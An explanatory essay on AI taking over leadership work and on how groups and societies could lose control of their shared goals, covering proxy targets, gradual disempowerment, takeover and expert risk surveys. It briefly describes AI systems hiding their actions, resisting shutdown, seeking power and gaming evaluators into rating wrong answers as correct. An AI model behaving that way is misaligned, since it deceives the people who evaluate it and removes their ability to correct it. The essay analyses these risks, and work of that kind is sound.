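# Handing leadership to AI: the risk of losing human control over shared goals

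## What leadership involves and what it means to lose control of a shared goal

Leadership means deciding what a group is trying to achieve and getting the group there. Managers do this in companies, ministers and senior officials in governments, and commanders in armed forces. In the past few years, some of these people have begun to pass parts of the job to AI systems. They ask a chatbot for advice on strategy, let software divide up a budget or manage staff, and in a few cases have given an AI system an official title. Some of these systems are AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little human direction.

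If a machine takes over enough of a leader's work, the people concerned may no longer be able to choose their collective goal, notice when they are missing it, or change it. A collective goal is the outcome that a group, whether a company, a state or humanity, has settled on or is acting to bring about. Losing control of it is a larger worry than bad advice from a machine, because colleagues give bad advice too and organisations have long experience of surviving it. Whether people would lose control depends on what leaders do and on what control means, which writers on AI disagree about.

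### The parts of a leader's work

The head of a town's library service, for example, chooses a goal, such as getting more children to read for pleasure. She allocates resources, which may mean closing a branch to pay for a van that visits schools. She directs the staff. When loans fall, she answers to councillors who can cut her budget or replace her. She also revises the goal from time to time, perhaps because the town has aged and pensioners now need the service more than children do.

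These jobs can be split between people and AI. An AI system could draw up only the staff rota, or it could suggest the goal while people do all the remaining work. Answering for results is the hardest job to hand over. Software can write the annual report, but it has no post or salary to lose, so a person still has to answer for choices made by the software or by someone else. Revising the goal is the job a group can lose without noticing, because nothing in an ordinary week forces anyone to do it.

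People can also hand each job to an AI to a greater or lesser degree. Delegating means giving a task or decision to another person or system whose work still serves the person delegating. At the lowest degree, the AI advises and a person decides. At the next, the AI decides subject to human approval; it might pick which branch to close, but the branch stays open until someone signs off. At the highest, the AI decides alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar scale based on the human's position: in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring, and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). In the last two positions the AI decides alone, under closer or looser supervision. Such a system may also act without being instructed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic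 General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes the term "delegated control" from Roman Yampolskiy's 2020 work. The term covers a system that acts on what it believes humans would approve of.

The degrees are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper, largely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the machine. An official who approves everything has left the AI to decide alone, even if the official is formally in charge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names this bias, but its requirement is modest. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, providers must deliver high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency.

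### Control as setting and getting goals

Definitions of control in management and engineering mostly concern getting a result and leave aside why anyone wanted it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly reach and to reach them reliably. The paper shortens this to the ability to "set and get goals".

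Nobody is in control of a goal that breaks the laws of physics, or of winning the lottery honestly, because nobody can reliably achieve either. Nobody is in control of the sunrise either, because it comes whether or not anyone acts. The four researchers leave the required degree of plausibility and reliability to the context and to whoever sets the goal, which makes the definition loose. It becomes looser where they allow an observer to infer a group's goal from its behaviour, since almost any result can then pass for the intended one. With companies and governments, it seems safer to start from what the group said it wanted.

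Chin and colleagues also distinguish the entity, which sets the goal, from the system, which the entity uses to reach it. An AI that sorts invoices is part of the system. Once an AI has a say in which goals the company pursues, it has moved some way towards being the entity, or part of it.

Being in control requires four things. First, the group must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. A retailer with failing shops may make a small revision, such as changing its range of products, or a large one, such as giving up its shops and selling only online. If it could do neither, it would be stuck with a goal it could not reach.

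It also needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and the cycle fails if any part of it does. In one of the paper's examples, a bus company reviews its routes using only data from people who use its timetable app, and cuts the routes that look empty. Older passengers hardly appear in the data, so the company's sensing fails even if it decides sensibly and acts promptly.

Capacity is the range of responses that a group has for the problems it meets. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, call this requisite variety, after Ashby's 1956 law that a system must have enough responses to counteract the disturbances its surroundings produce. An office that answers one freedom-of-information request without trouble may miss the legal deadlines when a thousand arrive together. A group with enough staff and money can still lack capacity. Chin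 and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a heating system strong enough to handle a blizzard can still fail in one if its owner has set it never to run at full power.

The remaining condition is that subordinates' goals are compatible with the group's, though they need not be the same. A delivery company has no reason to care that a driver wants to learn the guitar at weekends. Problems can arise when a driver's goals affect the deliveries. Suppose the company pays a bonus for each parcel delivered, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A dishonest driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. The number of scans is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the goal it is meant to represent. Critics said something similar happened on a larger scale at the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded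 staff for the number of additional accounts that customers opened, and where staff set up fake accounts. AI systems are also prone to pursuing proxies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

The four conditions overlap, and which one failed can depend on perspective. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. If launching that day was right, the shuttle lacked capacity, because its seals could not cope with the cold. The accident was also a misfit between goals if the pressure to launch often conflicted with the goal of launching safely. Both descriptions are true, and they lead to different repairs.

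### Whose control, and of which goal

A description of lost control should specify who lost it and at what level of goal. A strategic goal is a high-level one from which many smaller goals follow, and people can judge its success only after a long time. An operational goal is narrow and short-term, and someone can check the result soon after the work ends. Chin and colleagues put tactical goals between these two and ideals above all three. The level depends on whose perspective is considered. Hiring one driver is an operational matter for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver.

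Whether control has been lost may depend on whose goal is considered and at what level. If a driver steals a truck and its cargo, he is in control of his own goal, but the company has lost control of that delivery. It has probably not lost control of its business, since it can send a replacement truck. If an earthquake stopped most of its drivers at once, however, the loss of control over individual deliveries would spread to the business as a whole.

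The paper formalizes part of this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" when the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reach it reliably. A group is in control of a goal *g* if it has some system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is yes. To be in control overall, it must also be free to choose *g*, and must choose goals and systems for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is yes. A company could therefore be in control of each of its goals but not in control overall, if something else chose those goals. An audit of its results would not reveal this, because every target would be on track.

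### Losing the ability to set goals

Chin and colleagues describe three ways goal-setting can fail. In one of them, a group completely loses the ability to set goals. For example, a government that cannot convene, or whose parliament lacks the votes to pass any bill, still exists but sets no goals in the form of laws.

Partial loss of control is less clear-cut and can take several forms. A group may keep choosing goals it cannot reach, and use up resources it could have used to reach easier ones. It may choose goals that prevent it from achieving its other goals. Or it may work normally in most areas but be unable to decide in one, as when a parliament deadlocks on a single question. AI tools can lead managers to overestimate what their organisation can now do, and so to keep choosing goals it cannot reach.

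The third failure is an inability to change a goal. For example, an organisation might pay a great deal for an AI system that pursues certain goals, then keep those goals after they go out of date because replacing the system would be expensive. Changing goals too easily is also a danger. A research community can slide from wanting to publish good research to wanting to publish a lot of it, without anyone proposing the change.

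These problems are harder to catch with strategic goals, because it can take years to show that one is wrong. Organisations also set them rarely, so an AI has little data from which to learn to set them well. Chin and colleagues therefore suggest that groups let AI set operational goals, with checks, but limit it to analysis at the strategic level and not let it propose goals there. This would rule out much of what people want from an adviser. The researchers also write that organisations increasingly take their stated objectives from AI-generated roadmaps, but their evidence is thin. The firm they name, PromptQL, charges $900 an hour to help companies build and run AI analysts, which doesn't show that boards take their goals from a model.

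### The commoner meaning of "loss of control"

Most writing on AI risk uses "loss of control" to mean something other than losing control of a shared goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to mean that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead said there is "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that phrase. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

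In each of these definitions, people lose control of the AI. For Chin and colleagues, people lose control of the outcome they wanted, which an AI can spoil without gaining control of anything. For example, fake papers written by AI systems can overwhelm a journal's reviewers, even though each system would stop if its user switched it off.

Writers who use the more common meaning further divide it into active and passive loss. In active loss, the AI undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people stop exercising control because they rely on AI for decisions or for other things that society needs done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this distinction in a footnote. Its chapter on loss of control covers active loss, and its discussion of human autonomy covers part of passive loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on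 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concentrates on AI that seeks power, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that only behaves unpredictably.

That gives safety researchers a good reason to look there first, but people thinking about boards and ministries have more reason to look at passive loss, which requires no ill will or hidden purpose in the machine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this might happen in management. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that allow it, so managers hand over authority in small steps, each of which saves time or money, and nobody ever intends to give up control. This is a forecast, and competition may turn out to be weaker, or AI managers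 worse, than it assumes. When this process spreads across a whole society, it is called gradual disempowerment.

The broader definition also has a problem, because it covers so much that a deadlocked vote and a broken thermostat both count as some loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept this. They treat control as a matter of degree, and hold that losing it need not do any harm and that people often get it back. But the narrower definition draws attention to how hard control is to get back, which the broader one can obscure. This is a question of reversibility, meaning whether people can take back a delegated function without unacceptable sacrifice. It also matters when an AI merely does as it was told.

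A more radical objection is that nobody controls a government or an economy. Watson and Brezovec (2025), building on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, argue that outsiders can only "perturb" such systems and that control over them is a fantasy. They recommend watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. The reply seems right, and it implies that, because nobody ever steered a ministry perfectly, people's control after an AI arrives should be compared with the control they had before.

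### The control paradox

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) argued that a group can delegate without losing control. More control in one place tends to go with less in another, and a group may have to give up control of details to keep control of its goal. This is his control paradox. Chin and colleagues illustrate it with a shepherd, who can move the flock with a good dog and does not need to command each sheep. They also apply it to offices, where people hired to solve complex problems need room to work out the best solution, and a manager who restricts them too tightly can lose control of the larger result.

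The paradox comes from a trade-off between two of the four conditions. Rules that hold subordinates to the group's goals also limit what they can do, which reduces the group's capacity. If a delivery company dictated every turn, its drivers would get stuck at closed roads, but without any rules they might not deliver the parcels at all.

Delegating to an AI is therefore not in itself a loss of control. A manager who hands over scheduling may gain control over the things that matter to her, because she has more time for them. But delegation doesn't always have this effect. A shepherd who works with a dog stays in control because he picked the field, can see where the flock is, and can call off the dog. If the dog had picked the field, the sheep might get there faster, but the shepherd would have much less control.

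### An invented example: three bus routes

In an invented example, a council wants its residents to be able to reach work and hospital. It asks an AI system for a target to track, the system proposes a lower cost per bus trip, and the councillors adopt it. Route A carries 100,000 trips a year for £200,000, or £2 a trip. Route B carries 40,000 for £120,000, or £3 a trip. Route C, which goes to the hospital, carries 5,000 for £50,000, or £10 a trip. In this example, passengers who lose their bus do not move to another route.

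| Routes running | Trips a year | Cost a year | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 145,000 | £370,000 | £2.55 |
| A and B | 140,000 | £320,000 | £2.29 |
| A only | 100,000 | £200,000 | £2.00 |

Cutting the hospital route improves the target, and cutting route B improves it again, but each cut leaves the council serving its original goal worse. The first eliminates 5,000 trips and the second another 40,000. Unless all routes cost the same per trip, there is always one that costs more than the average, and removing it lowers the average. The target doesn't penalize the loss of trips, because trips that nobody can make any longer are left out of the calculation.

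By the more common definition, nobody here has lost control of an AI, because the system answered the question it was asked, its figures are correct, and the council can still switch it off. By Chin and colleagues' definition, control may have been lost, and the conditions help identify where. Cost per trip is a proxy that does not fit the goal. The council's sensing also has a gap, since it counts the people on the buses but not those left at the stop. Whether control has been lost also depends on the level of the goal and on whose goal it is. The operational goal of cheaper trips is going very well, while the strategic goal of access to work and hospital is failing. The finance department is in control of what it wants, but the patients are not.

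Human approval of the closure of route C would not have helped much, even though that is where one would expect it. The official signing off would have seen a correct calculation and an agreed target. Councillors had made the mistake earlier, when the AI was only advising, by accepting the target as a fair measure of what they wanted.

Saving money is not the error either. The council could use the £50,000 from route C to pay for 5,000 taxi rides to the hospital at £10 each and leave patients no worse off, but the target gives it no reason to do so.

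Whether the council has lost control or only made a mistake depends on what it can do next. If it also counts missed hospital appointments, or reads its letters, it can find out what happened, drop the target and run route C again. If it watches only cost per trip, the figures will look like success. If the operator has sold the buses and the drivers have taken other jobs by the time the council finds out, restoring the route may cost much more than £50,000 a year.

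## How a society could lose its say over its own direction by small steps

The council with the three bus routes could recover because passengers could complain, drivers could object, and voters could replace the councillors. Suppose instead that AI systems drove the buses and answered the complaints, and that taxes on the firms that owned those systems paid for nearly everything the council did. The town could still hold elections, but the council would need very little from the voters.

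Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose their say over their own direction even if no AI system seized power. Officials and private citizens would hand over work and judgement to AI in small steps, as managers might, and after enough of these handovers people would have little influence left over the economy, the state or their own culture.

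### Earlier versions of the worry

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed among existential risks a future in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the worry more concrete in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He thought sudden disempowerment unlikely. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, which is often not what they care about. This is the same proxy problem as in the bus routes example, but across a whole society. Christiano also described a more violent failure, in which training produces patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence, until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down.

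In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described one way companies could gradually cause a society to lose control over its direction. Firms automate their internal work to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated firms because those deals also close faster. Eventually the automated firms supply one another with everything they need and have no commercial reason to look after people as workers or customers.

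In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues used loss of control to AI decision-makers as one of three examples of threats that a society might have to adapt to. The danger, sometimes called value erosion, is that decisions gradually stop reflecting what people care about because people no longer make them.

### The argument, claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. They mean that shops stock food people like to eat and governments build roads people use, not that these systems are just or satisfy everyone.

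People keep the systems this way partly through explicit choices, such as voting, choosing what to buy, joining boycotts and going on strike. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit influence is the stronger one. It's also easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

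AI could remove the need for human workers. If a machine can do the job, an employer can ignore a strike, and a government that can run its offices without clerks has less reason to keep clerks content. People's explicit choices also lose influence, since a boycott by people with little money doesn't cost a company much.

Losing a restraint leads to harm only if something also pushes in a harmful direction. According to the paper, that push comes from the rewards these systems already offer for harmful behaviour. A company can profit by selling something addictive, and a state can gain by silencing its critics. AI systems that are better at pursuing profit or security would also be better at obtaining these rewards.

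Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so trouble in one can spread to the others. If all three drift from human control together, people may lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves. By then they would have no means of reversing the drift. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe and say it could plausibly end in human extinction.

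The early claims are about history and the later ones are forecasts, so they need different kinds of evidence. The paper offers mechanisms and historical parallels for the forecasts. It gives no probability of its own, but it quotes a personal estimate from one researcher, Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

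### The economy: people buy things because they are paid

People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it. That money comes from customers, most of whom earn it by working. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century.

If AI does the work, the income from it no longer goes mainly to workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI may compete for the complex tasks too, which would leave people with no other work to move to.

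People could lose influence without their incomes falling. In a hypothetical economy, households buy 70 of the 100 units produced each year. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, and households, now living on benefits and dividends, buy 140. They have twice as much as before, but their share of all purchases has dropped from 70% to 14%. A firm deciding what to make next would look mainly at demand for the other 860 units, which might be data centres and power stations for running more AI. The paper calls this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities.

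The households in this example may not have lost anything they should miss. Shops in rich countries serve poor customers now, even though those customers account for a small share of spending. But some things, such as land, can't grow tenfold. If AI firms bid for the same land and energy as households, rents and fuel bills could rise faster than household incomes, making households poorer in absolute terms as well as relative ones. The size of this loss depends on how much land and energy AI needs, and on whether governments reserve some for people.

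Warning signs could come late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations from Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over tasks one after another. Wages grow for a while, then collapse before AI has taken over all the tasks, so a government watching wages would see no sign of trouble for years. Firms and students who expect a job to disappear also have less reason to invest in the skills for it, so human ability can decline before AI can do the work.

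### The state: governments listen to people they need

Governments have needed their people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A state that competes with its neighbours wants workers who can read and soldiers who are willing to fight, so it has a reason to open schools and extend political rights.

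The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI profits might have the same effects.

Norway doesn't fit this view well. It was a democracy before it began earning large sums from oil in the 1970s, and it still is one. Institutions that people built while the state depended on them can apparently survive when it depends on them less. That is only partly reassuring, because oil can't do the work of teachers or police, and the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians for those jobs.

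Policing also matters because police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. A government that wants to fire on a crowd has to find people willing to shoot, and those people may have relatives in the crowd. Automated weapons would remove that check, and AI surveillance might help a government stop a protest before it grew. A ruler could then gain the influence that the population lost, which is why people fear that obedient AI officials could concentrate power. That concern applies to Albania's AI minister for public procurement.

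Being needed has not always protected people, though. Slave plantations depended on human labour as heavily as any enterprise has, and their owners obtained it by force. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, which has usually required law, organisation and some physical safety. So AI would remove one support of popular influence, but people may be able to strengthen the others.

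### Culture: harmful ideas used to need human followers

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, while others spread by exploiting them. Until now, this exploitation had a limit, because a movement that ruined its members would eventually run out of members or lose to healthier rivals.

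AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could in principle keep spreading without doing people any good. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. People could then get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. It also spread because people found it interesting enough to share, so it is poor evidence that culture can carry on without people.

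Companionship is a more ordinary route. Few people have friends with limitless patience, and AI systems can easily supply patience. As more conversation, news and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it may become cut off from everyone else. The paper compares the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before.

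Culture is the least developed of the three cases, and it exposes a difficulty in the whole argument. If a system is judged by whether it gives people what they want, a culture shaped by AI could pass by changing what they want. Bales makes a related point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. Voters would still get their way, and satisfaction surveys wouldn't detect the problem, so anyone checking would have to examine how people came to hold their views.

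### Why one system might not rescue another

Societies use some systems to correct others, as when states regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same kind of influence can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. An AI-driven economy would have more money to spend this way, and AI might find opportunities for influence more effectively than human lobbyists do.

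Even a successful correction can create a similar problem elsewhere. Suppose machines take most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI firms and sending everyone a monthly payment. This restores household incomes, but citizens now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes. The government could then threaten to stop its critics' payments. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

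The tobacco example also supports the other side. Governments in many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and smoking fell. If influence between systems has no built-in direction, it can repair damage as well as spread it. Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that AI makes damage more likely than repair. Their reason is that the same incentive to use AI operates in all three systems at once. That makes a general drift plausible, but it doesn't show that the drift must reinforce itself. The tobacco reforms also took decades and relied on doctors, campaigners and officials whom the industry couldn't easily replace.

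### Competition, and whether the law can hold it back

People could in theory decline to hand anything over to AI, but this is doubtful, mainly because of competition. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that managers delegate to AI because rival firms do. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms can copy an AI system if they have the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay people at least the minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules, while few such requirements apply to AI. States face similar pressure, because a government that keeps humans in charge of defence or economic planning may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Competition between AI developers adds to the pressure by bringing more capable systems to market sooner.

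This pressure is greatest where results arrive quickly. A firm using AI to set prices or order stock can gain customers within weeks. Strategic goals take years to judge, so a company that lets AI choose them gains no prompt market advantage over one that refuses, though executives may still do it out of fashion or fear. Public bodies often have no direct competitor. A town council doesn't go bankrupt because the next town has automated its planning department. Competition therefore explains why people would lose control over operational decisions better than why they would lose control over strategic ones. Leaders could lose control over strategy later if the automated parts of their organisation became too fast and complicated for them to direct.

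Critics can also argue that a parliament could require a human decision for certain matters, so that every competitor would bear the same cost. Airlines, for example, must still fly large passenger aircraft with two pilots, although one would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. But they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't.

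The reply is persuasive, but the comparison with pilots suggests which rules are likely to last. An inspector can see whether there are two people in a cockpit, but it's much harder to see whether a manager weighed a decision or just signed what the software produced. A rule about who signs will probably stay in force even as managers stop weighing what they sign, so legislators would do better to protect things an outsider can observe, such as the number of trained staff. Rivalry between states is harder to deal with, since no inspector has authority over all of them.

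### Owners and voters still have legal power

On one view, people might stop working without losing control, because AI systems don't own companies or vote. Shareholders could dismiss an AI manager, and voters could elect a party that promised to restrict AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that English landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Their example shows that legal ownership of assets can stop keeping a group in control as the economy changes. However, many aristocrats stayed rich, and they lost power to other people, so humanity as a whole lost none.

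Much of the disagreement comes down to the difference between most people losing influence and humanity losing control. If a few thousand shareholders controlled the AI systems and everyone else lost influence, humans would still decide what happened. For humanity to lose control, the owners would have to lose it too. Kulveit and colleagues think they could, because AI work may become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, and some systems might in effect come to own themselves. The first would worsen an existing problem, since shareholders already struggle to supervise human managers. The second seems less likely to happen by accident, because courts or legislators would have to allow it or fail to prevent it.

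Voters could likewise keep the right to vote but have less power to change anything with it. Ministers might keep passing laws while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Few politicians would then understand the system well enough to offer voters a real alternative. That would be a serious loss of control, but easier to reverse than the paper's worst case, provided that governments still obeyed election results and people could still learn how the system worked.

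### AI advisers that serve the public

Honest AI systems that did what people wanted could warn people that they were losing control. An AI able to run a ministry should be able to notice when ministers no longer understand what it does, and tell them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its own user or designer isn't enough. The public can lose influence even when every system follows its instructions, for example when a company's AI helps it lobby against a tax and a ministry's AI cuts the ministry's staff.

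A warning also doesn't remove the incentive to delegate. A manager may know that the whole industry is delegating too much and still expect to lose customers by delegating less. It would help if many people could make a binding agreement. The paper allows for this, since it recommends better tools for forecasting and bargaining, and AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully while keeping up with competitors. Whether such delegates can match the AI working for large companies may depend on who pays for the computing power.

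Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help a group agree. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) studied a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants in small groups wrote their opinions on a social or political question. The system drafted statements that the group might agree on and predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

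The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated the AI's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. A virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population produced similar results.

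A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the system didn't check whether the opinions it received were factually correct. The task was also easier than politics because no money or office depended on the statement, so nobody had much reason to manipulate the process. A system that drafts a statement of what a group believes has considerable influence over the wording, and in a real dispute the parties would care who had built it. The experiment shows that AI can help people state a shared goal, but not that a government or company would then act on it, and gradual disempowerment threatens that second step.

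### Which kind of disempowerment this would be

Bales distinguishes three meanings of human disempowerment. Domination occurs when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, where power is roughly the ability to make people act as they otherwise wouldn't. Such power can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how players train, with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, for instance to get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

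Bales wrote about AI systems that actively seize power, but the three terms are also useful for describing voluntary delegation, and disenfranchisement fits it best. A society could hand its main decisions to AI and remain well fed, so people can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. The households that bought twice as much while their share of the economy fell to 14% would be in roughly this position. They would be incapacitated only at the later stage, when people can no longer afford land or energy.

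It is less clear whether delegation amounts to domination. Delegation begins with consent, as it does between players and their coach, and a group that can withdraw its consent hasn't obviously been dominated. But the people who hand over a decision are often not the people it affects. A minister can agree to let AI assess benefit claims without the claimants' consent. Consent also means less once nobody can withdraw it. A generation that inherited AI-run institutions and had no way to regain control of them might reasonably call that domination, even if earlier generations had agreed to the handover.

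Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. This conclusion concerns takeover, in which AI systems have to overcome human opposition. Less capable systems might be enough to disenfranchise people who delegate decisions to them, because there is no opposition to overcome. The more extreme outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment*, such as an economy that runs without people and deprives them of resources, still require very capable AI.

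### Human control was never complete, and not all of it was good

Most people have little say over their government or employer today. A factory worker whose plant is closed by someone on another continent may not see why it would matter if a machine had made the decision instead. As in the earlier reply to Watson and Brezovec, the fair comparison is between people's control after AI and the limited control they had before.

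Kulveit and colleagues accept that past societies did terrible things under human control. They argue that even the worst regimes needed people to run them, which gave those people some influence and meant that a regime fell if it failed to meet basic needs. A regime that needed nobody could last much longer. This argument is strong if AI can replace people almost completely. If a tenth of the work still needed humans, the people doing it might have great bargaining power, as small groups of dock workers or air traffic controllers sometimes do now.

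Some loss of human control might be welcome. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a public losing democratic control, though he doesn't settle which kinds of disempowerment would be acceptable. The example shows that "humans are in charge" is too weak a goal, because it leaves open which humans are in charge and what the rest can do about them.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm raised a different doubt in *A New Control Problem?* (2022), questioning the way writers on AI risk tend to assume that more control is better. People consider self-control a virtue but think it wrong to have complete control over another person. Nyholm argued that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least because of what that wish represents. Vacek, in *Two Remarks on the New AI Control Problem*, replied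 that people could aim for considerable rather than complete control. He also doubted that control over another person is always a moral problem, since in some relationships one person properly answers for another's actions or acts on another's behalf.

Vacek's first suggestion also seems right for institutions, given Di Nucci's control paradox. But the dispute is about control over machines, while gradual disempowerment is a loss of control over a society's goals. People could give a robot much freedom and still choose their own government. Control over a society's goals seems much closer to the self-control that Nyholm praises than to mastery over someone else.

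### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 risks from AI, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition of this risk covered people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become mentally weaker. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

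Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and one in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

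In the first scenario, the five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, and loss of human agency was not among them. In the second scenario, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so its average was between 5% and 10%. Practical efforts reduced the experts' average severity rating for every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, so they expected such efforts to help but not to remove the danger.

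Saeri and colleagues report that experts across the study differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, which the averages obscure. For loss of human agency, one panellist put that probability at 10% without new measures and 5% with them, and gave gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another expected the world to neglect the problem for five years, even though those years might offer the best chance to avoid the worst outcomes. One panellist held users primarily responsible for acting, while another named the developers of general-purpose AI. The related risk of relying too much on AI ranked eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns, but 20th by severity.

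These figures don't measure the probability that humanity permanently loses control. The scale counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a society can survive. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts had to use the highest level of severity wherever several kinds of harm were possible, which would tend to raise the scores. The five-year limit would tend to lower them, since the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could take much longer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture severe harm from security threats than from gradual social change. They also note that experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues do. The study is good evidence that many specialists take loss of agency seriously, but it can only weakly support an estimate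 of how likely the full scenario is.

### The four conditions in this scenario

People would formally keep the ability to set goals. They could still vote, pass laws and hold shareholder meetings, and for a long time they could probably still change course. But this ability would weaken as leaders came to depend on AI to tell them what the choices were. In the paper's worst case, this condition would fail as well.

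People would fail to notice the loss early on, because GDP, tax revenue and perhaps wages could all look healthy while human influence declined. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, or how complex new laws are, as a sign of whether people can still follow them. These measures are rough, and a company has little reason to report that its directors approve whatever the AI suggests.

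Society as a whole would gain capacity, since AI could respond to more problems than people can, and do so faster. But as people lost skills and bargaining power, they would become less able to act without the AI systems they might need to correct.

Companies and ministries would drift away from the goals of the people they were meant to serve, because they would no longer need those people. This failure is unusual because it could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its company or ministry asked.

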